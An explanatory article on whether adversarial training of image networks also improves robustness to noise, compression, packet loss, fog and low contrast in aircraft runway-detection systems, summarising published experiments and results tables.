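# Whether adversarial robustness improves robustness to weather, lighting and sensor degradation in aircraft vision

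## Two kinds of robustness and how each is measured

Aircraft vision systems use a neural network to identify runways, other aircraft or objects on the tarmac in camera images. A network looking for the runway on approach might mark the wrong strip of ground because mist has faded the runway markings. It might make the same mistake in clear air if an attacker with access to the image data has changed the pixel values by amounts too small for a pilot to notice. Resistance to the attacker's changes is called adversarial robustness, and resistance to mist, blur, noise and other unintended degradation is called corruption robustness. Engineers usually increase adversarial robustness through adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an algorithm has altered to cause as much error as possible. Researchers have disagreed about whether this training also improves corruption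 robustness.

Airbus is developing a Vision Landing Application that reads runway features from onboard cameras in real time (Airbus, 2026). It is meant to provide an independent source of position that would allow automatic landing at airports without advanced ground equipment, though the company calls the work research and far from certification. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of about 110,000 synthetic runway images, describes how such a system works. An object detector draws a bounding box around the runway. The system crops the image to that box, and another stage locates the runway's corners and edge lines. A geometric calculation then turns those points into the aircraft's position and attitude. Because every later stage depends on the box, a bad one could compromise the entire landing guidance system, according to *Robust Vision-Based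 Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025).

Warwick's *Eclipse Tests Daedalean's AI-Based Visual Awareness System* describes a small jet whose nose camera is used both for landing guidance and for detecting other air traffic. A single degraded image could therefore keep the system from finding the runway or warning the crew about traffic.

An Airbus research leader told IMV Europe that a landing system must handle adverse weather, and *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists attacks as one of three significant challenges for runway detectors. The public training images contain few examples of either. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), the original version of the dataset, limited the main task to clear daylight without clouds or precipitation. Bougacha and colleagues kept this limit, partly because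 some of their image sources cannot render night or bad weather, even though weather and time of day belong in a system's operational design domain (the stated conditions in which it is meant to work). Mist is therefore a distribution shift for a network trained on these images, because images with mist differ from those used in training.

### Adversarial training and the perturbation radius

In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights θ to make a loss L, a number that grows with the error, as small as possible on average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

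$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image drawn from the training distribution D, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the pixels from an allowed set S. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that most increases the loss on each image, and the outer minimization finds the weights that keep the loss low under those changes.

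Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so the training algorithm approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose a pixel has the value 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, the allowed change is 8 and the step size is 2. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel to determine whether raising or lowering that pixel would increase the loss. If raising this pixel would increase the loss, its value becomes 122. Every other pixel also moves by 2 in whichever direction increases the loss. In the projection step, the algorithm moves any pixel outside its allowed range, here 112 to 128, back to the nearest limit. It then recomputes the gradient on the altered image and repeats the process.

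Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps from a random starting point for each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Seven steps of 2 levels could change a pixel by 14 levels, so the limit of 8 does restrict the attack. Training then updates the network's weights using the altered image and its original label. Another method needs less computation because it takes a single step of full size, but Mądry and colleagues found that, at large limits, networks trained this way had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

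Adversarial training reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% of images correctly.

The set S is nearly always norm-bounded, meaning that the size of the change, measured by a mathematical distance called a norm, cannot exceed a limit ε, the perturbation radius. The images within this limit form a "ball" around the original. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

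These limits allow quite different changes to an image. A radius of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by about 3% of the full range. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image moved by that much, the ℓ2 length of the change would be about 1.7, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit. But the ℓ2 limit would let a single value move by half the range if no others moved.

Mist falls outside both balls. Thin mist that brightens every pixel by 40 levels changes the image by five times the ℓ∞ limit, though a pilot could still see the runway through it. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) note in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that ordinary image degradations generally lie very far from the clean image by these measures. The training objective therefore does not guarantee any improvement in mist, and any improvement that does occur is transfer, a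 gain in one kind of robustness after training for another.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong even as a model of attacks, because simple algorithms can detect nearly all images that AutoAttack alters by that much. AutoAttack is the set of four attacks that RobustBench runs in sequence.

### What a certificate covers

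Running attacks against a network gives only an upper bound on its adversarial robustness, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no image within a stated set around a given input produces a wrong output. Croce and colleagues note that certificates give a lower bound, which is often very pessimistic because a proof can fail even when no successful attack exists.

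*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a prototype Airbus network that classifies objects seen during taxiing as aircraft, vehicles, persons or none of these. The study checked changes in noise, brightness and contrast separately around each of the 1,145 test images that the network classified correctly. The network was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. The paper describes this result as somewhat reassuring, because brightness and contrast vary unpredictably outdoors.

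In this comparison, "noise" means the full ℓ∞ ball, in which every pixel can change independently in the worst direction, unlike a camera's random sensor noise. A brightness change shifts all pixels by the same amount, so every brightness change of a given size lies inside the noise ball of that size. The network therefore could not have been less robust to brightness changes than to noise of the same size.

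Robustness proofs for runway detectors cover only tiny pixel changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, tested a small detector on 40 synthetic clear-weather images of one Icelandic airport. They counted a box as stable if its overlap with the true box, divided by the area the two cover together, provably stayed at 0.5 or more under every allowed change. With their best method, 97.2% of boxes were stable at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0004, 75.0% at 0.0006 and 27.8% at 0.0008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0008 is about a fifth of one grey level and a fortieth of the commonly used radius of 8/255. The proofs covered larger changes when brightness shifted uniformly, with 66.7% of boxes stable at a shift of 0.008, or two grey levels.

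Size also limits the proofs. To keep them tractable, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) scales the LARD images down to 32 × 32 pixels and replaces detection with a yes-or-no question about whether a runway is present.

A certificate also guarantees nothing about images outside the sets it specifies. The proof for a clear picture of a runway does not extend to the same runway in mist, and a proof for a misty picture would cover only that picture and its near neighbours.

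### Corruption robustness as an average

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both kinds of robustness through the error set E, the set of all images on which a network is wrong. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q a distribution of degraded ones, such as the same scenes in fog. Then:

$$\text{corruption robustness} = P_{x\sim q}[\,x\notin E\,]$$

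$$\text{adversarial robustness} = P_{x\sim p}[\,d(x,E)>\varepsilon\,]$$

Corruption robustness is the probability that the model is correct on a randomly drawn foggy image. Adversarial robustness is the probability that the model makes no error on any image within distance ε of a clean image, so it depends on how close the nearest error is rather than how common errors are.

A network can do well on one kind of robustness and badly on the other. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out that random noise must be very strong to fool most networks, while a tiny worst-case change is enough for virtually any image. This is because random noise almost never points in the few directions where a small change causes an error.

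The usual measure of corruption robustness comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 simulated degradations, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images, which makes 75 degraded versions in all. The result is ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C is its small-image counterpart. The types fall into four groups:

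- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The benchmark's 15 test types do not include rain. The closest is "spatter", rain or mud on the lens, which is one of four extra types provided for tuning a model before the test. Researchers are asked not to train on the 15 test types, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network copes with degradations it has not met before.

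### How an average can hide fog

RobustBench scores a network by its average accuracy over all corruption types and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the mean corruption error. For each type, they add up the network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that hard types do not dominate. They then average the 15 ratios. Both scores give fog one fifteenth of the weight and noise, which has three types, one fifth.

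The invented figures below show what can follow. Each is an accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Degradation | Number of types | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 | 50 | 75 | +25 |
| Blur | 4 | 70 | 77 | +7 |
| Fog | 1 | 88 | 70 | −18 |
| Contrast | 1 | 82 | 60 | −22 |
| All others | 6 | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| **Average over 15 types** | | **72** | **77** | **+5** |

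The adversarially trained network is five points better on average, but its error rate in fog is 30%, compared with 12% for the ordinary network. If 60% of the degraded images an aircraft encounters on its routes were foggy, 20% low in contrast and 20% noisy, the ordinary network would score 79% and the adversarially trained one 69%, reversing the ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness with weights that approximate how often each degradation occurs in the real world. The benchmark uses equal weights for convenience, but they don't match the weather at any airport.

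Results from Kireev and colleagues resemble the invented table. ℓ2 adversarial training at a carefully chosen radius raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.6% to 83.4%. Accuracy improved on all four groups of degradations, including weather, but fell on fog and on contrast. Even a breakdown by group would not have shown those losses.

A score can also measure either accuracy under degraded conditions or the drop from clean accuracy, and the first matters more for a landing system. The two measures can rank an adversarially trained network differently against a standard one, because adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy. A network that goes from 87% in clear air to 80% in fog has lost less accuracy than one that goes from 95% to 85%, but it is wrong more often in fog.

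Adversarial training may improve robustness to a given degradation, reduce it or have no effect. Ford and colleagues expected an improvement because they treat adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images as two forms of the same phenomenon. Their evidence comes mainly from Gaussian noise. Adversarial training might have no effect if the two kinds of robustness are separate properties, and *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites an earlier argument for this view that concerns rotations and translations of the image. Training could reduce robustness if a network learns to resist small pixel changes by relying on features that the weather removes. The effect can also vary by degradation, and in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues the same training improved accuracy under noise but reduced it in fog.

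## Sensor noise and compression artifacts

A camera sensor adds random noise to every image, and the noise is stronger relative to the picture in low light. An encoder compresses images before they are sent over a radio link, and the link may lose some of the data. Adversarial training clearly helps with noise. It also helped with JPEG compression of still images, but it lowered accuracy in an experiment on video damaged in transmission.

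### Why errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford and colleagues use a classifier with a flat decision boundary to explain the link between noise and attacks. An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space, and a flat boundary divides that space in two. If the classifier labels a clean image x₀ correctly, every version of x₀ on the other side of the boundary is an error, so the error set E is a half-space.

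Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in a random direction. Only the part of the movement that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy image becomes an error when that number exceeds d, the distance from x₀ to the boundary. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for d gives:

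$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Suppose the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error lies 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the clean image. A typical noisy copy lies much farther away, at about σ√n, because the small changes to all n pixel values add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so that distance is about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. An attacker who knows the right direction needs to move the image less than a twentieth as far as the noise does.

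This gap grows with the number of pixels. If an image had three values, a typical noisy copy would lie 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error at 0.23. In a 1024 × 576 colour video frame, with about 1.8 million values, the same noise would typically move the image by 133, but the nearest error would still be 0.23 away if the error rate stayed at 1%. A network that processes images from a high-resolution aircraft camera can therefore have a low error rate in noise and still be easy to attack.

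The formula also gives the reason to expect adversarial robustness to carry over to sensor noise. If adversarial training doubled the distance to the boundary from 0.23 to 0.46, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would fall from 1% to about two in a million.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, both increased the distance to the nearest error and the amount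 of noise the network could tolerate, but adversarial training mainly increased the distance and Gaussian augmentation mainly increased the noise tolerance.

The formula is only roughly accurate for individual images. With noise at σ = 0.08 added to an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" error is 0.246 away, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

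### The isoperimetric inequality

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for error sets of any shape. Among all error sets that a noisy image hits with a given probability, a half-space has the fewest noisy images close to it. This is the Gaussian version of the classical isoperimetric result that a disc has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area.

Let q be the distribution of noisy copies of x₀, and let μ, which is below one half, be the share of them that the network gets wrong. For every distance ε:

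$$P_{x\sim q}[\,d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\,]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right-hand side reaches one half when ε equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. The half-space model gives the same expression. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network's architecture or training.

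This proves that a network's errors can be far from noisy images only if its errors in noise are very rare. At σ = 0.6, a network would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep errors at a distance of 5, which is a barely visible change in an ImageNet photograph.

The theorem does not prove that adversarial training improves accuracy in noise, because it concerns distances measured from noisy images, while adversarial training protects the area around clean ones. Also, a low error rate in noise allows a large distance but does not guarantee it.

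The proof does not cover degradations other than noise, because it relies on the Gaussian distribution, in which every pixel varies independently. Fog changes whole regions of an image together, so a network that is robust to attacks could still have any error rate in fog. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast.

### Accuracy under noise, pixelation and JPEG

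Those experiments compared versions of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training, and the adversarially trained version was the model that Mądry and colleagues had released. For Gaussian augmentation, Ford and colleagues added noise to each training image at a level drawn at random between zero and a maximum. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, excluding Gaussian noise from the overall score. The figures below are percentages averaged over the five severities.

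| Degradation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | 91.1 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8 | 81.8 | 82.2 |
| **All types** | **76.3** | **80.9** | **81.2** |

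Adversarial training cut the error rate on images with shot noise from 40.7% to 17.2%, and on JPEG-compressed images from 22.8% to 14.6%. The adversarially trained network was only about 87% accurate on unaltered images, so compression lowered its accuracy by about two points, compared with about 18 for the ordinary network.

Pixelation and JPEG compression mostly alter high-frequency content, the fine detail of an image. A network trained to resist small changes to individual pixels probably relies less on that detail. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by three points under elastic distortion, which bends the shapes in the image. The gain under impulse noise was smaller than under shot noise, perhaps because impulse noise turns scattered pixels fully dark or bright, whereas the attacks used in training could change each value by at most 8 levels.

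Gaussian augmentation did better than adversarial training on every kind of noise in the table and on JPEG and pixelation. The two methods had nearly the same overall score because Gaussian augmentation did worse on blur and low contrast. With training noise of up to σ = 0.4, Gaussian augmentation's overall score fell to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network. Even a network trained on noise can misclassify many new noisy images. A network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

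Object detectors showed a similar pattern. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) trained detectors with adversarial examples and tested them on COCO-C, a set of everyday photographs with the 15 common corruptions applied. Average precision rose for all 15 corruptions, with the largest gains under noise, at 4.36 points for Gaussian noise and 4.08 for shot noise. One detector gained an average of 2.7 points on the corrupted images, more than five times its gain on clean ones. The CIFAR-10 classifier, by contrast, lost about eight points on clean images.

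Other known defences against these corruptions work better than adversarial training or plain Gaussian noise. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) extends AugMix, a method that blends several randomly transformed copies of each training image, by adding wave patterns of random frequency and direction to the possible transformations. The error rate on CIFAR-10-C was 27.0% with basic training, 10.9% with AugMix and 9.9% with the wave patterns added. On the harder CIFAR-100-C, at the highest severity, accuracy rose by more than ten points under several kinds of noise and digital corruption, and fell substantially only under impulse noise and contrast changes. The wave patterns also helped against a simple attack that adds the single most damaging wave to every image. At one attack strength, the error rate fell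 from 83% with AugMix to 15%.

### An exception in handwritten digits

On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced robustness to noise. Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST model released by Mądry and colleagues. Under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under "pepper" noise, which blacks out random pixels, it was 27.5% accurate, compared with 81.4%. The two models were almost equally accurate on clean digits, at 98.4% and 99.2%.

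Nearly every pixel in MNIST is either black or white, so a network can resist small attacks by treating everything darker than some threshold as black and everything lighter as white. Earlier researchers observed that this network seems to do so. Small attacks cannot push a pixel across the threshold, but if the threshold is mid-grey, noise at σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of pixels across it, and the network then reads each of them as the opposite colour. The half-space model fails here because thresholding makes the decision boundary far from flat.

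A camera image of a runway contains a full range of greys, so a network could not apply this trick without losing most of the picture. The MNIST result still shows that a good score against attacks does not prove robustness to noise, which needs its own test. Ford and colleagues recommend such a test as a quick check on new defences. They ran it on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, and none of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. One of them compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it.

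### Newer tests of adversarial training against noise

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 229 models, seven datasets and 13 training methods. Adversarial training improved robustness to random noise in general, usually more than methods designed for that purpose. *PRBench* cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for separate noise-training methods.

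Their main score counts only images that a network already classifies correctly without noise. It therefore leaves out the errors that adversarial training adds on clean images. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network gets right both with and without noise. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 under Gaussian noise, the results in per cent are:

| Noise size | Ordinary training | Training on Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
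|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 93.3 | 83.8 |
| 0.03 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 83.4 |
| 0.08 | 58.7 | 86.1 | 81.0 |
| 0.10 | 41.9 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| 0.12 | 29.0 | 65.8 | 76.7 |

By this measure, the ranking depends on the amount of noise. In weak noise, adversarial training does worse than no special training. Training on noise is best in moderate noise, and adversarial training is best only in strong noise. The noise-trained network falls behind there because its accuracy drops quickly once the noise exceeds the level it was trained on. This fits the results of Ford and colleagues, whose noise-trained network was trained on stronger noise and beat the adversarially trained one. If engineers can measure a camera's noise level, training on noise of that strength is the better choice. It was also faster on the benchmark, taking 3 seconds per pass through the data compared with 30 for adversarial training.

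Robustness from noise training transferred poorly to adversarial attacks, so an operator cannot rely on it for protection against them. Ford and colleagues had found that Gaussian augmentation gives moderate adversarial robustness, but in *PRBench*, a network trained on uniform random noise classified only 0.05% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 49.5% for the adversarially trained network.

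*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) explains why the two kinds of training overlap by proving a lower bound on the probability that a network stays correct under random perturbations. The numerator in the bound is proportional to the average loss over noisy copies of an image. The share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong is at most this average divided by the smallest loss an error can have. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an error has a loss of at least 0.69, because the network has given the right class a probability of one half or less. If the average loss is 0.07, at most about 10% of the noisy copies can be errors.

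Gaussian augmentation directly reduces a model's average loss under Gaussian noise. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir instead estimate that average from adversarial examples, giving less weight to examples with higher loss. Without the weights, their method is standard adversarial training. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training therefore act on the same average, but standard adversarial training puts extra emphasis on rare worst cases. In the paper's experiments, adding the weights to standard adversarial training could improve its robustness to noise. The method assumes Gaussian perturbations, so this argument applies to noise and doesn't address fog or glare.

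*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) also found that Gaussian noise differs from other natural image modifications. The study injected noise into a network and shaped it to match how the network's internal activity varies when attacks or natural modifications change its input images. Gaussian noise was the only natural modification that produced about as much adversarial robustness as the attacks did. Robustness to one natural modification mostly did not transfer to others.

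### Noise followed by JPEG compression

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the finest patterns most coarsely, because people notice them least. Coarse rounding leaves visible seams between neighbouring blocks, called block artifacts.

Ford and colleagues found that light compression, too slight for a person to notice easily, can undo the benefit of noise training. They trained an ImageNet classifier with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4. The classifier was 57% accurate when they added the strongest Gaussian noise from the ImageNet-C benchmark to test images in memory. It was only 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which have the same type and strength of noise but are saved as JPEGs. In one example, it identified a noisy image of a space shuttle with 99%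 confidence but called the compressed version a submarine.

Averaged over the five severities, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27 points on uncompressed images (from 40.3% to 67.5%), but by less than four points on the JPEG files (from 36.6% to 40.3%).

On ordinary photographs degraded only by JPEG compression, the noise-trained network was 63.6% accurate, compared with 56.2% for the network without noise training. It coped with noise and with compression separately but failed when compression followed noise. This is probably because JPEG's rounding removed some of the finest variation in the noise and left a pattern tied to the 8 × 8 blocks, so the noise no longer varied independently from pixel to pixel as it had in training.

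The CIFAR-10-C files are not compressed, so this effect does not distort the CIFAR-10 accuracies above. Ford and colleagues could not test an adversarially trained ImageNet model because nobody had released a robust one at the time, so it is still unknown whether adversarial training has the same weakness.

On an aircraft, the sensor adds noise before any encoder compresses the frame. A laboratory that adds synthetic noise after decompression tests the easier case, and its result could be tens of points too high. This problem does not arise if the network reads uncompressed data straight from the camera.

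### Compressed video

Video standards save more space than JPEG because successive frames are similar. *Lost in Transmission* (Chang and Fu, 2022) explains that the common H.264 standard stores a few complete frames, called keyframes. For the frames in between, it stores only the differences from earlier frames. It also rounds the data, as JPEG does, and at low data rates whole blocks of the picture become blurred or flat squares. A distant aircraft or a person on the ground may be smaller than one of these squares.

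Rudol, Doherty and colleagues (2024), in *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation*, measured how compression affects person detection in real drone footage. They compressed 69 minutes of aerial video from four locations, chosen to vary the weather, season and background, using H.264 and two newer standards, H.265 and VP9, at data rates from 20 megabits per second down to 50 kilobits per second. They ran several person detectors on more than 8,200 frames for each standard and rate.

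The detectors' scores dropped very little at bitrates down to 2.5 megabits per second, and in some cases down to 1. Below that, they fell quickly with H.264 and more slowly with VP9 and H.265. Rudol and colleagues chose the fastest encoder settings to keep delay low, so slower settings would give better pictures at the same bitrate.

Two of the detectors first shrink every frame to 300 × 300 pixels. They were less accurate than the others on good video, but their scores hardly changed as the data rate fell, presumably because shrinking the image had already discarded the detail that compression damages. Adversarial training similarly lowers accuracy on clean images but reduces the accuracy lost to compression.

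O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, found the same threshold behaviour in 50 surveillance videos. Moderate H.264 compression did not harm a YOLOv5 detector, but strong compression did, especially in poor light and with fast-moving targets. Retraining the detector on compressed images raised its score on heavily compressed video by at most 1%.

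Neither study tested adversarial training, but together they suggest that it would help little with compression. An ordinary detector already performs well under mild compression, and heavy compression removes information from the image. If training on compressed images recovers at most 1%, training on small adversarial changes is unlikely to recover more. Raising the data rate or using a newer compression standard helps more.

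### Lost packets

A radio link can also lose parts of the video, which the encoder sends in packets. *Joint Source-Channel Optimization for UAV Video Coding and Transmission* (Wu, Cao and Yang, 2024) notes that congestion and packet loss can occur when the video needs a higher data rate than the link can carry. A drone's link capacity fluctuates, so a safe rate can quickly become too high. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) adds that loss is more likely in networks of fast-moving drones, where connections keep changing, and that a tall building can cut a drone off from its operator.

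If a lost packet held part of a keyframe, the decoder fills the gap with wrong content and applies the later differences to it. This causes smeared colour or blocks that drift with the movement in the scene until the next keyframe. With a keyframe every two seconds, an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second would fly 140 metres with a damaged picture. Averaging the detections from successive frames reduces the effect of sensor noise, which differs from frame to frame, but helps much less with an artifact that persists across frames.

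The common corruptions degrade single images and mostly affect the whole frame, so they do not cover video compression, bit errors or packet loss. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) therefore added these as separate tests for video classifiers. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) simulates bit errors by randomly corrupting the encoded data, and presents them as a stand-in for link failures, not as recordings of real ones.

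Chang and Fu sent standard video datasets through simulated network links and measured how well neural networks then performed action recognition, object tracking, object segmentation and video captioning. Captioning scores barely changed at 1% packet loss. The table gives the scores for the other three tasks on a scale of 0 to 100. The tracking and segmentation scores measure how well the neural network locates an object.

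| Packets lost | Action recognition | Object tracking | Object segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 61.6 | 81.7 |
| 0.1% | 79.9 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| 1% | 77.1 | 51.8 | 68.2 |
| 10% | 50.7 | 25.6 | 40.8 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 16.4 | 7.1 |

At 1% loss, action recognition had dropped by about three points, tracking by about ten and segmentation by more than 13. Action recognition needs only one answer for a whole clip, so a few bad frames matter little, whereas tracking and segmentation need a position in every frame, as finding a runway does.

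Chang and Fu also tested adversarial training on an action-recognition network, using a small dataset of short clips. On clean video, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 52.5% at the smallest perturbation radius they tried and to 45.3% at the largest. On a simulated Wi-Fi link with little capacity and nearly 5% packet loss, it lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 37.6% and 32.6%, respectively. Accuracy also fell on the other five simulated links.

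The network with the strongest adversarial training was wrong more often than the ordinary one under every condition. The bad link lowered its accuracy by only 12.7 points, compared with 21.5 for the ordinary network, so a score based on the drop from clean accuracy would have favoured adversarial training. The experiment is limited evidence because it used single-step adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues had found unreliable at large radii, and because the loss of accuracy on clean video was unusually large. But there is little reason to expect adversarial training to help here, since a lost packet can replace a whole region of the picture, a change far outside any perturbation radius in use.

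Changes to the system around the network worked better. Sending the video at a lower resolution, with a network trained for that resolution, raised accuracy on the bad link from 43.3% to 55.2% but lowered it by about three points on clean video. A filter that rejected unusual-looking clips raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 52.1%, but also rejected 11% of the clean clips. Switching to H.265 lowered accuracy to 38.8%. The drone detectors of Rudol and colleagues had done best with H.265, but their test limited the data rate without losing packets. In Chang and Fu's simulation, H.265 at its default settings cut more frames from the end of the clips.

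## Fog, haze and low contrast

Fog and haze lay a pale veil over a scene and make everything behind it fainter. Adversarial training does its clearest harm here. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment that showed gains under noise and compression, Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network averaged 72.7% accuracy in simulated fog, compared with 90.4% for the ordinary network. At low contrast it averaged 77.0%, compared with 92.2%. The gap widened as the degradation became more severe:

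| Severity | Fog, ordinary training | Fog, adversarial training | Low contrast, ordinary training | Low contrast, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 94.2 | 84.6 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 93.7 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 92.5 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 85.7 | 55.3 |

In the lightest fog, the adversarially trained network was about eight points less accurate than the standard one, roughly the same gap as on clean images. In the densest fog, it was 32 points less accurate and misclassified more than half of the images. A landing system trained this way would therefore lose the most accuracy when the crew can see least.

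Gaussian augmentation did even more harm. With training noise of up to σ = 0.1, accuracy at the highest severity was 38.0% in fog and 19.4% at low contrast, on a task where random guessing gives 10%. The harm therefore also occurs without training on attacks, and it probably comes with any training that makes a network insensitive to small pixel changes.

### Results on other networks and datasets

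The size of the contrast loss is less certain than that of the fog loss. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) also reports 77.0% accuracy at low contrast for an adversarially trained network, but its ordinary network reached only 82.3%, so the loss was about five points rather than 15. The loss in fog was 17 points, almost the same as before.

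Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, found larger drops in accuracy with a smaller network, adversarially trained at the usual radius of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 56.4% in fog and from 75.1% to 41.2% at low contrast. It also fell by 14 points on clean images, so the general effect of adversarial training accounts for less than half of either drop.

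The harm also appears on ImageNet, where the images are larger and more varied. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) lists error rates for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 66 in fog and 71 at low contrast. The adversarially trained one scored 118 and 111, making more errors than the much older AlexNet. Its error rate on clean images was also nearly double the ordinary network's, at 46.2% compared with 23.9%, which accounts for much of the difference.

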